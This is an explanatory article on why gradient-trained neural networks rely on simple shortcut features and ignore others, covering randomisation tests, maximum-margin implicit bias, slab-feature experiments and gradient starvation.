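# Why gradient-trained networks rely on some predictive features and ignore others

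## What it means for a feature to be present, represented or used

A neural network that classifies images is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them until its outputs match the labels of a set of example images. In most such sets, more than one property of the image predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone classifies most photographs correctly and fails only on polar bears. Shape is an almost perfect guide, but a rule for recognising the outline of a bear is much more complicated than a rule that checks whether the animal is white. A large network has enough parameters for both rules, but after ordinary training it often relies on one of them. High accuracy on photographs like those in the training set does not show which one it uses.

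A feature is any property of the input, such as one coordinate, a direction, part of an image or the colour of an animal. A shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but may not do so in deployment. For example, whiteness predicts "swan" in the training photographs but not on Svalbard, where other animals are also white. A core feature predicts the label in both settings, as the animal's shape does in this example.

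### Three levels

A feature is *predictive* if someone who knows only its value can guess the label better than chance on the training distribution. This depends only on the data. A feature is *represented* if its value can be read from the network's internal activations, the numbers that the intermediate layers compute for a given input. Researchers usually test this by fitting a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to those activations. The network *uses* a feature if changing only that feature changes the network's output.

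A small network can represent a predictive feature without using it. Suppose each input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The network has four hidden units, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The output is the first unit minus the second, which equals $x_1$, and the two units that respond to $x_2$ have output weight zero. The feature $x_2$ predicts the label perfectly, and the hidden units represent it, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)=x_2$. But the network does not use it, because changing the sign of $x_2$ does not change the output.

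Deleting the two idle units leaves $x_2$ predictive and no longer represented. But a probe for $x_2$ would still score 100% on the training data, because $x_1$ is in the activations and the two coordinates always agree there. To find out whether a network represents one of two correlated features, an experimenter has to score the probe on inputs where the features differ.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general result that a readout can recover a variable $M$ from some representations even though the classifier's prediction depends only on another variable, so setting $M$ by hand does not change the prediction. The same paper proves that activations can also carry information about $M$ that no readout can turn into an accurate estimate of it. For example, if the activations contain only $M^2$, a readout can recover the magnitude of $M$ but not its sign.

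This also happens outside toy constructions. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and fitted linear decoders to the upper layers of two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Before any training, the decoders could recover colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A second set of images showed large letters made of many copies of a small letter. From that same layer of an untrained AlexNet, decoders could identify both the large and the small letter with over 60% accuracy, where chance is 4.3%. Training a network to classify one feature made that feature more decodable and the others less so, though decoding accuracy for the others stayed above chance.

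A linear probe can decode features from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about any label, so decodability doesn't show that training made a network rely on a feature. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) proposes that this happens because a wide enough random nonlinear expansion of the input makes almost any smooth function of the input linearly readable. When a layer stores many features in overlapping directions, a linear probe can also miss one that is present.

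Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that neuroscientists found the same gap in the brain. The category of an object a person is looking at can be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those regions predict how the person will categorise it. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the distinction in terms of causal inference. Decodability is an association and use is the effect of an intervention, so evidence that a feature is decodable does not establish that the network uses it. The gap also matters in practice, because retraining only a network's last layer can make it use a feature that it already represented but had not been using.

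### Testing for use by randomisation

To say that a network uses a feature is to make a claim about how its output changes when the feature changes, so the natural test is to change the feature. Shah and colleagues split the input coordinates into a set $S$ and the remainder, $S^c$. They take a labelled example and replace its values on $S$ with those of another example drawn at random. Across the whole data set, the $S$ coordinates keep their usual distribution but lose their connection to the label. The *S-randomised accuracy* is the network's accuracy on these hybrid inputs. They also report the S-randomised AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every positive example gets a higher output than every negative one and about 0.5 when the output carries no information about two equally common classes.

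With balanced classes, an accuracy of 0.5 after randomising $S$ means that the network does no better than chance without the information in $S$. If accuracy stays the same, the network does just as well without that information. To conclude that a network relies *only* on $S$, an experimenter needs both an accuracy of 0.5 after randomising $S$ and no change after randomising $S^c$. The first result is not enough because, if the label is the product of two coordinates that are each $\pm1$, randomising either one lowers accuracy to 0.5 in a network that depends equally on both.

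Even the two halves together can mislead if accuracy is the only measure. Take the two-coordinate data from before, where $x_1=x_2=y$, and consider three possible output functions (with ties settled by a coin toss):

| Output function | Accuracy, $x_1$ randomised | Accuracy, $x_2$ randomised | Output on a positive example before and after randomising $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1, then 1 |
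| $2x_1+x_2$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3, then 3 or 1 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2, then 2 or 0 |

By accuracy, $2x_1+x_2$ looks exactly like a function that ignores $x_2$. It does use $x_2$; the coordinate is simply never strong enough to overturn a decision. AUC picks up part of the difference, because after $x_1$ is random a positive example still outranks a negative one three times in four. Randomising $x_2$, however, leaves the ranking perfect, and only the raw outputs give the dependence away. This is why Shah and colleagues compare the full distribution of outputs before and after, and speak of invariance only when the two essentially coincide. (Several of their networks met that standard, on data with one simple feature and dozens of complex ones.)

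The method descends from permutation importance, introduced by Leo Breiman in 2001, which measures how much worse a model's predictions get when one column of the data is shuffled. Its main weakness is that the shuffled inputs may be unrealistic. Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that permuting pregnancy status in a data set that also records gender creates pregnant men. In their simulations, a known linear formula combined ten features, two of which were strongly correlated with each other. Random forests and small neural networks fitted to 2,000 such examples appeared to rely on the correlated pair more than on three other features with the same true coefficient, and often more than on a feature with a larger one. Linear regression on the same data ranked the features correctly. The error came from how the flexible models behaved in regions where they had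 seen almost no data.

The two possible outcomes of the test deserve different amounts of trust. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that the average squared change in output under this kind of resampling is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. Unchanged outputs are therefore very strong evidence that the network does not use the feature. A change shows that the output depends on the feature for some inputs, but those inputs might never occur naturally. For swans and bears, the mismatched combinations do exist, as black swans and polar bears. For many other pairs of features they don't, and then a low randomised score shows that the network's function depends on the feature but does not predict any failure that a user would see.

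### The network and how it learns

Much of the theory concerns one architecture, the two-layer ReLU network:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x).$$

Each of the $k$ hidden units takes a weighted sum of the input coordinates and replaces negative results with zero. The output $f(x)$ is the sum of the units' values, weighted by $v_j$, and its sign is the predicted label. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the average loss over the training set changes with each parameter, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, each step usually uses a random batch of examples, a variant called stochastic gradient descent.

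These networks are typically overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit the training set in many different ways. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that most parameter settings that fit the training data would do badly on new data, yet gradient methods tend to find ones that do well, even with no explicit penalty on complexity. This preference among settings that fit the training data equally well is called implicit bias. Which features a network uses is one aspect of it, since networks that rely on colour, shape or both can all have zero training error.

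The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss (or cross-entropy). Write $m=y\,f(x)$ for the *margin* of an example, which is positive when the network classifies it correctly and large when it does so with confidence. The loss is $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its derivative is

$$\ell'(m)=-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

By the chain rule, the step that gradient descent takes is proportional to

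$$\sum_{i}\frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}}\;y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. Each example pushes the parameters towards a larger margin on itself, with weight $1/(1+e^{m})$. At $m=0$, where the network has no opinion, the weight is 0.5. At $m=2$ it is about 0.12 and at $m=5$ about 0.007. An example that the network gets badly wrong, at $m=-5$, has a weight of about 0.993.

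The weight depends only on the margin, regardless of which feature produced it. Suppose colour by itself has raised a photograph's margin to 5. The photograph also shows a shape, and a network that used the shape would do better on polar bears. But the photograph's contribution to learning about shape is now multiplied by 0.007, a weight about 75 times smaller than at the start. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) builds a theory of feature learning on this effect. The weight never reaches zero, so learning about shape slows but doesn't stop completely, and what happens in the very long run is a separate question.

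### The long run: maximum margin

For linear models, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, that question has an exact answer. Suppose the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some $w$ classifies every example correctly. Doubling that $w$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite $w$ is best and the length of $w$ grows without limit. Its direction does settle down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it converges to the direction of

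$$\hat w=\arg\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{for all } i.$$

This is the *maximum-margin* separator: of all the boundaries that classify the training set correctly, it keeps the nearest example as far away as possible. (The distance from an input to the decision boundary is the *input margin*, which is a different quantity from $m$. Scaling up $w$ raises $m$ and leaves the input margin alone.)

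The gradient weights explain why. If two examples have margins of 5 and 10, their weights differ by a factor of about 150. Once $w$ has doubled in length, the margins are 10 and 20, and the factor is about 22,000. As $w$ grows, the examples closest to the boundary supply practically the whole gradient, and the direction of $w$ slowly turns to increase their margins. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but for almost all data sets the distance from the limiting direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$, so halving that distance means roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues add that this bias is specific to gradient descent, and that the optimiser Adam has a different one.

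Suppose a linear classifier is trained on examples $x=y\,(a,b)$, where two features both determine the label $y$ but may differ in scale. The maximum-margin solution is proportional to $(a,b)$, and the weights learned by gradient descent from zero point in that direction from the first step. Features of equal scale get equal weight. With scales of 3 and 1, the larger feature supplies nine tenths of the output and the smaller one tenth. The input margin, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, is larger than either feature could provide alone. If networks behaved like this, they would rely on all the predictive features and would be hard to fool with small changes to the input. Shah and colleagues take the brittleness of real networks as a sign that the linear setting leaves something out.

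For two-layer ReLU networks the known guarantee is weaker. Once gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps has reached a low enough loss, the parameters converge in direction to a KKT point of a maximum-margin problem. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) credits this result to Lyu and Li and to Ji and Telgarsky. Vardi notes that a KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be even a local optimum. Vardi also notes that the problem concerns the size of the parameters, whereas the linear theorem concerned distances between inputs and the boundary, so a network can satisfy the theorem and still have a boundary that passes very close to the data.

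### Very wide networks as linear models

Linear theory also applies to very wide networks, which can behave like linear models. Near its random starting point $\theta_0$, a network is approximately $f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$. This is linear in the parameters, with the entries of $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ acting as input coordinates. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied the inner product of these gradient vectors for two inputs, which measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on the other. They proved that this inner product, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), stays constant throughout training as the layers become infinitely wide. The network then learns as a fixed kernel method does. Under squared loss, the error along a component of the kernel with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays like $e^{-\lambda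 t}$: at $t=1$, a component with $\lambda=5$ has under 1% of its error left, and one with $\lambda=1$ still has 37%. The architecture, the random initialisation and the data therefore determine, before training begins, what the network learns first. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes this as the lazy regime, where internal representations are essentially frozen, and contrasts it with the rich regime, where they adapt to the task. Large initial weights can also make training lazy, as *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows for a two-layer ReLU network. Networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit, so proofs in the NTK regime describe a simplified version of the networks that people use.

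### Two measures of harm

A network that relies on few features can have perfect test accuracy, so the harm has to show up in some other measurement. One is *robust accuracy*, the share of examples that the network still classifies correctly under the worst possible perturbation of size at most $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\hat x-x\|\le\delta}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(\hat x)=y\}\Big],$$

where $\hat y(\hat x)$ is the predicted label for the perturbed input. An example counts only if the network gets it right and its input margin exceeds $\delta$. Let an input have 100 coordinates, each equal to the label. A classifier that looks only at the first coordinate has an input margin of 1, while one that adds up all of them has an input margin of $\sqrt{100}=10$. Both are 100% accurate on clean data. At $\delta=2$ the first has a robust accuracy of zero and the second still has 100%.

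The other measurement is accuracy on the *minority group*, the examples on which the shortcut disagrees with the label. The remaining examples are the majority group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds data set for this purpose by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 with standard training fitted every training image, including those 56, and reached 97.3% accuracy on test images overall, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Average accuracy barely reflects such failures, because a group that makes up 1.2% of the data can lower the average by at most 1.2 points.

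A network can have a large input margin on the majority group and still fail on the minority group. If the shortcut has a scale of 10 and the core feature a scale of 1, a network that uses only the shortcut has an input margin of 10. No perturbation of size 2 can flip its prediction on a majority example, but it gets every minority example wrong.

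## One simple feature beside many complex ones

A rule about a bear's outline is more complex than a rule about its colour, but nobody can say by how much. Shah and colleagues therefore built artificial inputs one coordinate at a time, so that they could measure the complexity of each predictive rule.

### Linear and slab coordinates

Their inputs combine three kinds of coordinate:

| Coordinate | Where the classes lie | Linear pieces needed | Best accuracy from it alone |
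|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | positives between 0.1 and 1, negatives between −1 and −0.1 | 1 | 100% |
| Noisy linear | the same, except that 10% of examples fall at random between −0.1 and 0.1 | 1 | 95% |
| Slab, with $s$ slabs | $s$ separate intervals that alternate between the classes | $s-1$ | 100% |

With three slabs, the negative class is in the middle of the line and the positive class is at both ends. For a suitable $c$, the function $|x|-c$ separates them, and its graph has two linear pieces. Five slabs require four pieces, and seven require six. The fewer linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy out of a feature, the simpler the feature is by definition.

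The slabs lie symmetrically around zero, so each class has as many examples on the left as on the right. A slab coordinate can therefore have no linear correlation with the label even though it predicts the label perfectly.

A typical data set has 50 coordinates, of which the first is simple and the other 49 are complex. In one version, the simple coordinate is linear and the others are 5-slabs. In another, it is a 5-slab and the others are 7-slabs, and in a third, it is linear but noisy and the others are 7-slabs. A random rotation mixes the coordinates so that no feature corresponds to a single input number. Gradient methods fail on slab-like features when the number of slabs is very large, but they learn five or seven slabs quickly. To check this, Shah and colleagues deleted the simple coordinate, and the same networks reached 100% accuracy from the slabs with the same number of examples.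 So if a network doesn't use the slabs when the simple coordinate is present, a lack of capacity or data can't be the reason.

### A theorem about the first steps

Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for even simpler data with $d$ coordinates. The first coordinate equals the label. The second is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 on every negative example and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability on every positive one. The other $d-2$ are Gaussian noise. The model is a two-layer ReLU network with $k$ hidden units. Its output weights $v_j$ are fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt k$, while its hidden weights start very small and are trained. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, so every example whose margin $m$ is below 1 has equal weight in the gradient and the rest have none. The theorem requires at least on the order of $d^2$ training examples.

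After a bounded number of steps, and with high probability for large $d$, the network makes almost no errors on new data. The weights of hidden unit $j$ on the linear coordinate, the slab coordinate and all the noise coordinates together are then

$$|w_{1j}|\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt k}\Big(1-\frac{c}{\sqrt{\log d}}\Big),\qquad |w_{2j}|=O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk\log d}}\Big),\qquad \|w_{3:d,j}\|=O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k\log d}}\Big),$$

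where $c$ is a constant. Up to logarithms, the linear weight is larger than the slab weight by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The slab weight has hardly moved from its random starting value.

The difference comes from the size of the gradient on each coordinate. As long as every margin is below 1, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes a unit's weight on coordinate $i$ by $\eta v_j$ times the average of $y\,x_i$, counting examples on which the unit is inactive as zero. On the linear coordinate, $y\,x_1$ is always 1 and the unit is active on about half of the examples, so the weight moves by about $\eta v_j/2$ at every step. On the slab coordinate, $y\,x_2$ is $+1$ for a quarter of the examples, $-1$ for another quarter and 0 for the rest. The two quarters nearly cancel, leaving a small remainder proportional to the unit's initial weight, so a tiny initial weight produces only a tiny update.

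After about $4/\eta$ steps, the linear weight reaches $2v_j$. On a positive example, the contributions of the $k/2$ units with positive output weights then add up to $\frac k2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt k}=1$. The margins are now close to 1, where the hinge loss becomes flat, and the weights on the slab coordinate have barely begun to grow.

The theorem covers training only up to just before this point. With the logistic loss, the pull on the slab would continue at a shrinking weight, and the theorem doesn't describe the result. The constants in the proof also require $d$ to be above $e^{800}$. So the theorem identifies a mechanism, but the evidence for inputs of ordinary size has to come from experiments.

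### What trained networks did

Shah and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units and applied the randomisation test. When they randomised the simplest coordinate, the AUC fell to 0.50. When they randomised all the complex coordinates together, it stayed at 1.00:

| Data | Complex features | AUC, simplest feature randomised | AUC, all complex features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
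| Linear beside 5-slabs | 49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear beside 5-slabs | 249 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab beside 7-slabs | 49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab beside 7-slabs | 249 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Randomising every complex feature also left the whole distribution of raw outputs on positive examples essentially unchanged in the smaller networks for which they plotted it. Convolutional and recurrent networks behaved the same way, as did fully connected networks with other activation functions, with Adam or RMSProp as the optimiser, with dropout, and with initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size.

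The theorem does not cover the rows with 5-slabs and 7-slabs. Neither kind of coordinate is linearly correlated with the label, so the cancellation that held back the slab in the theorem applies to both. The networks still used only the 5-slab.

Another experiment started with a network that already relied on 7-slabs and trained it on data with an added linear coordinate. The network learned to use the linear coordinate but still depended partly on the slabs. When its starting weights were mixed with random weights, and the random weights made up at least half of the mixture, the trained network relied only on the linear coordinate. What a network learns before a simple feature becomes available therefore affects which features it ends up using.

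Shah and colleagues tested the same question on photographs, where simplicity can't be measured by counting linear pieces. They joined images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one class, a zero sits above a photograph of a car. In the other, a one sits above a truck. Four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) all reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. When the digits were randomised, their AUC was between 0.50 and 0.54, and when the photographs were randomised, it stayed at 1.00. Yet the photographs alone are nearly sufficient, since a GoogLeNet trained to tell the cars from the trucks without any digits reached 95.4% accuracy. Two other choices of digits and photographs gave the same result.

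In that comparison, the ignored half was slightly less predictive than the digit, so ignoring it did not reduce accuracy. In the noisy linear data, the simple coordinate is less predictive, allowing 95% accuracy, while each of the 7-slabs allows 100%. Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples, searching 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each. The best version of each network scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. Randomising all the 7-slabs left those scores practically unchanged, while randomising the simple coordinate reduced them to chance.

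The networks' accuracy on the *training* data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is surprising because a threshold on the noisy coordinate gets about 2,000 of the training examples wrong. The networks must have memorised most of those examples, because the way they fitted them did not carry over to new data. A single slab feature would have classified them all correctly. The shrinking gradient weight of well-classified examples can't be the whole explanation, because the examples on the wrong side of the threshold still contributed large gradients.

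### The cost in robustness

Suppose a classifier for the slab data applies a separate rule to each of the $d$ coordinates and takes a majority vote. To flip the decision, an adversary has to change at least half of the votes. Changing a vote requires moving its coordinate by at least 0.1, because the nearest examples are that far from a threshold. The whole perturbation therefore has a length of at least $0.1\sqrt{d/2}$, which is 0.5 for 50 coordinates and grows like $\sqrt d$. If the classifier uses only the linear coordinate, a displacement of just over 0.1 flips the examples nearest the threshold and one of just over 1 flips any example, regardless of $d$.

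Shah and colleagues confirmed this by computing universal adversarial perturbations for trained networks. Each is a single small vector that damages a network's predictions when added to inputs in general. The simplest feature accounted for 99.6% of the perturbation for the linear coordinate beside 5-slabs, 99.9% for the 5-slab beside 7-slabs, and 99.3% for the digit above the photograph. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on the slab data had essentially the same perturbation. This fits the otherwise puzzling finding that perturbations computed for one network often work on another.

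Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks, a standard remedy, did not change which features the networks used. Shah and colleagues tested it on a noisier version of the data, in which the linear coordinate allows only 75% accuracy. Single networks scored 75%, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten, because every member relied on the same coordinate and made the same mistakes. When all the features were equally simple 5-slabs, different networks relied on different ones. Single networks trained on too few examples again scored about 75%, but an ensemble of ten scored about 20 points higher.

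The other remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on worst-case perturbed versions of the training images. On the joined images, it raised accuracy under pixel changes of up to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) from practically zero to over 98%. But the networks still ignored the photographs, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and can be recognized on their own even after such changes.

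A harder synthetic test combined ten 5-slabs, separated by narrow gaps, with ten 7-slabs, separated by wide gaps. Networks with 1,000 units per layer used only the 5-slabs and became fully robust to perturbations of length 0.25. The 5-slabs can provide robustness up to a length of about 0.3. At that length and above, a robust classifier would have to use the 7-slabs too, but training failed and the networks did no better than chance.

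### Theory beyond the slab data

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, analyzed the end result of training two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero. They assumed logistic loss, infinitesimally small steps, and data that are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every example $x$ the training set also contains $-x$ with the opposite label. If the initial weights are small enough, the network converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier, even though it could represent very complicated boundaries. This happens with probability at least $1-2^{-(k-1)}$, where $k$ is the number of hidden units, so with ten units the probability is at least 99.8%.

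The proof has three stages. In the first, the weights are so small that the network's output is near zero on every example. All examples therefore count equally in the gradient, and the hidden units don't influence one another. Each unit turns towards the average of $y\,x$ over the training set, or towards the negative of that average. In the second stage, the units grow while keeping these two directions, so the network behaves like one with two hidden units. In the third, this effectively two-unit network turns to the maximum-margin direction.

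However, the symmetry condition excludes slabs. It requires $x$ and $-x$ to be in opposite classes, but a slab feature has the same pattern of values on both sides of zero, so it would put them in the same class. Under this condition, the linear classifier also has the largest margin that any such network can achieve for its weight norm, so preferring it does not reduce the margin.

Training can produce a straight boundary even when a curved one would have a larger margin, but this requires asymmetric data. Lyu and colleagues constructed such a case by adding three positive examples to any linearly separable data set. One lies far out in the direction of the maximum-margin separator, and the other two lie far out on either side, only just within the positive class. When training starts from small weights, the first point dominates the average of $y\,x$ and so sets the direction of the units.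 They keep that direction for the rest of training, which makes the boundary straight.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, dropped the assumption that a straight boundary exists. Their analysis of early training rests on the function

$$G(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x_i),$$

which measures how well a single unit with weights $w$ agrees with the labels of the $n$ examples. (They use a very slightly smoothed ReLU.) While the weights are small, a unit that points in direction $\hat w$ grows exponentially at the rate $|G(\hat w)|$, provided that its output weight has the matching sign. Exponential growth turns modest differences in rate into huge differences in size. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that, for small enough initial weights, each unit either lines up with a direction in which $|G|$ is as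 large as possible or remains negligible. The data determine these directions, and adding more hidden units doesn't add any. The pattern persists until the weights have reached ordinary size.

For the linear and 3-slab coordinates of the earlier theorem, the function $G$ equals $1/4$ in the direction of the linear coordinate, the largest value possible, and $1/8$ in the direction of the slab. By the time a unit along the linear coordinate has grown 10,000-fold, a unit held along the slab would have grown only 100-fold. If it were not held there, the unit would turn toward the linear coordinate, because $G$ increases steadily from the slab direction to the linear one. This gives the same answer as the theorem of Shah and colleagues without using the hinge loss.

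Tsoy and Konstantinov then applied the analysis to data on which a linear rule fails. Positive examples cluster at both ends of one axis and negative examples at both ends of another. Here $|G|$ has four equally high maxima, one for each cluster. In a simulation with 4,096 hidden units, almost all units ended up pointing in one of those four directions, and the few that did not had smaller weights. Tsoy and Konstantinov also show that only these four directions remain after infinitely long training, assuming that a network with only four units converges as it does in their simulations. The bias in this case is toward building the function out of few directions. It cannot be toward straight boundaries, since no straight boundary fits the data.

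*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) had already defined simplicity bias in terms of a few directions in input space. A network shows the bias if its output is essentially a function of a low-dimensional projection of the input. This definition extends the randomisation test from sets of coordinates to subspaces. An experimenter combines the projected part of one input with the remaining part of another and checks whether the network's output matches its output for the first input. The definition does not require a list of features in advance, so it also applies to natural data.

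Morwani and colleagues prove that if one direction separates the classes linearly, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer depends primarily on that direction. This holds however many complex features are also present, even if using them would make the classifier much more robust. They also found that networks trained on Waterbirds and on ImageNet photographs depended on a low-dimensional projection of their input. These small networks took features from a pretrained ResNet-50 as input, so the experiments do not show which properties of the raw image a deep network would rely on.

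### What becomes of the ignored photograph

This leaves open whether a network trained on the joined images represents the photograph without using it or fails to represent it. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this with all ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 from small initial weights on images in which each digit always appeared with the same class of photograph. They then paired digits and photographs at random, so that the digit gave no information about the photograph's class, and fitted a linear classifier to the last layer's activations to recover that class.

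The classifier's accuracy in recovering the photograph's class peaked at about 45%, compared with 10% for chance and about 90% for a network trained the same way on photographs alone. The digit could be recovered with 99% accuracy. So the network represented the photographs, but poorly. Recovery of the photograph's class also got worse late in training, falling by about 8 points between the 64th and the 256th pass through the data. This drop appeared only when the linear classifier was trained with a small penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, its accuracy held steady, but its weights grew to about 50 times the size. The last layer still contained the information about the photograph, but the scale of that information had become tiny compared with that of the digit. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest stopping training early if the network may later be adapted to a task in which the simple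 feature no longer works.

Changing how the network trains can make it *use* the photograph. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) returns to the original task, with zeros above cars and ones above trucks, and trains a four-layer fully connected network on it in up to 50 rounds. The first round is ordinary training. Afterwards, Yunis computes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix except the last, which breaks the matrix into separate directions ordered by how strongly it amplifies them. The three strongest input directions go on a list of forbidden directions. The next round starts from fresh random weights, and every training step removes any component along a forbidden direction from the gradients and the weights. Each round adds three more directions to the list, without anyone specifying which half of the image to avoid.

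To measure the effect, Yunis replaced one half of each test image with the corresponding half of an image from the other class and kept the label. In the early rounds, swapping the digits produced an error rate of nearly 100% and swapping the photographs changed almost nothing, as in the original experiments. In later rounds, the photographs determined most of the predictions. Swapping them produced error rates of 60% to over 70%, while the error rate from swapping the digits fell below 50%.

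The gain came with higher error on ordinary, unswapped test images, although training error stayed near zero in every round. The first layer's strongest directions show why. In the first round they are digit detectors. In later rounds they respond to finer and finer detail in the digit, until little except high-frequency detail is left there and the network starts relying on the photograph. A late network thus uses the photograph in place of most of the digit, which it can no longer access. Similarly, the slab networks learned the complex features once Shah and colleagues had deleted the simple one, but this procedure finds the dominant feature by itself.

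Evidence from inside these networks is weaker than the evidence from swapping. A linear probe for car or truck, fitted to the combined middle layers of five networks, scored 65.1% for early rounds and 69.3% for late ones, but the late figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points. Two variants failed, leaving the networks reliant on the digit. In one, Yunis treated each weight matrix as one long vector before projecting, which rules out almost nothing in so many dimensions. The other was ordinary training with Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker directions in each matrix relatively larger updates.

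The method barely helped with a larger network. Yunis trained ensembles of ResNet-18s on part of ImageNet and tested how well a linear classifier could use their features to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. The ensemble with forbidden directions scored 30.4%, against 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis's explanation is that a network barred from using one direction can encode the same information along another. Penalising each new network for representing images in the same way as earlier ones raised the score to 35.7%. For small language models trained on simple stories, that penalty did no better than varying the random starting weights.

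## A strong feature that stops a weak one from being learned

Training favored a simpler kind of feature over the slab features, but it can also favor one feature over another of the same kind just because it is larger. Suppose every input is $x=(4y,\,y)$, so both coordinates determine the label but the first is four times as large. If a linear classifier starts from $w=0$ and trains on the logistic loss, its weights have the same ratio as the scales from the first step onward, as in the earlier example with scales of 3 and 1. The coordinates' contributions to the margin therefore stay at 16 to 1.

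When the margin reaches 4.6, the gradient weight of every example has fallen to 1%, and the weak feature contributes $4.6/17\approx0.27$ to that margin. If the network had trained on the weak feature alone to the same loss, that feature would have contributed all 4.6.

Part of this gap arises because the network learns the weak feature slowly even when trained on it alone, needing 17 times as many steps to reach 4.6. After the same number of steps, the weak feature alone would have reached about 1.7, so the strong feature has cut its contribution from about 1.7 to 0.27.

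The weak feature still contributes to the margin here, but its reduced contribution is too small to change a decision. Reversing its sign lowers the margin from 4.6 to about 4.1. If the strong feature is a shortcut that points the wrong way in deployment, the margin is $-4.33+0.27$ and the classifier is wrong every time. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) draws this distinction between contributing to a decision and determining it for two coordinates of equal size. A shortcut that correlates with the label gets some weight, but the classifier follows it only if that weight exceeds the core feature's, which doesn't happen while the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

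The weak feature disappears from the output as well only if the ratio grows during training. This can happen if a weight's growth depends on its current size, as in a network with two trained layers. Suppose each weight in the example is the product of two trained numbers that start equal, and each product starts at 0.0001. Both weights now grow exponentially, the first at four times the rate of the second. By the time the margin is 4.6, the first has grown about 11,500-fold and the second only about 10-fold, so the weak feature contributes only 0.001 to the margin. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a shortcut can hold back another feature in a network whose features change during training.

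### Frequent and rare features

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named the effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their model, the features differ in frequency instead of size. Every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction $p$ of those examples also contain a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify the class.

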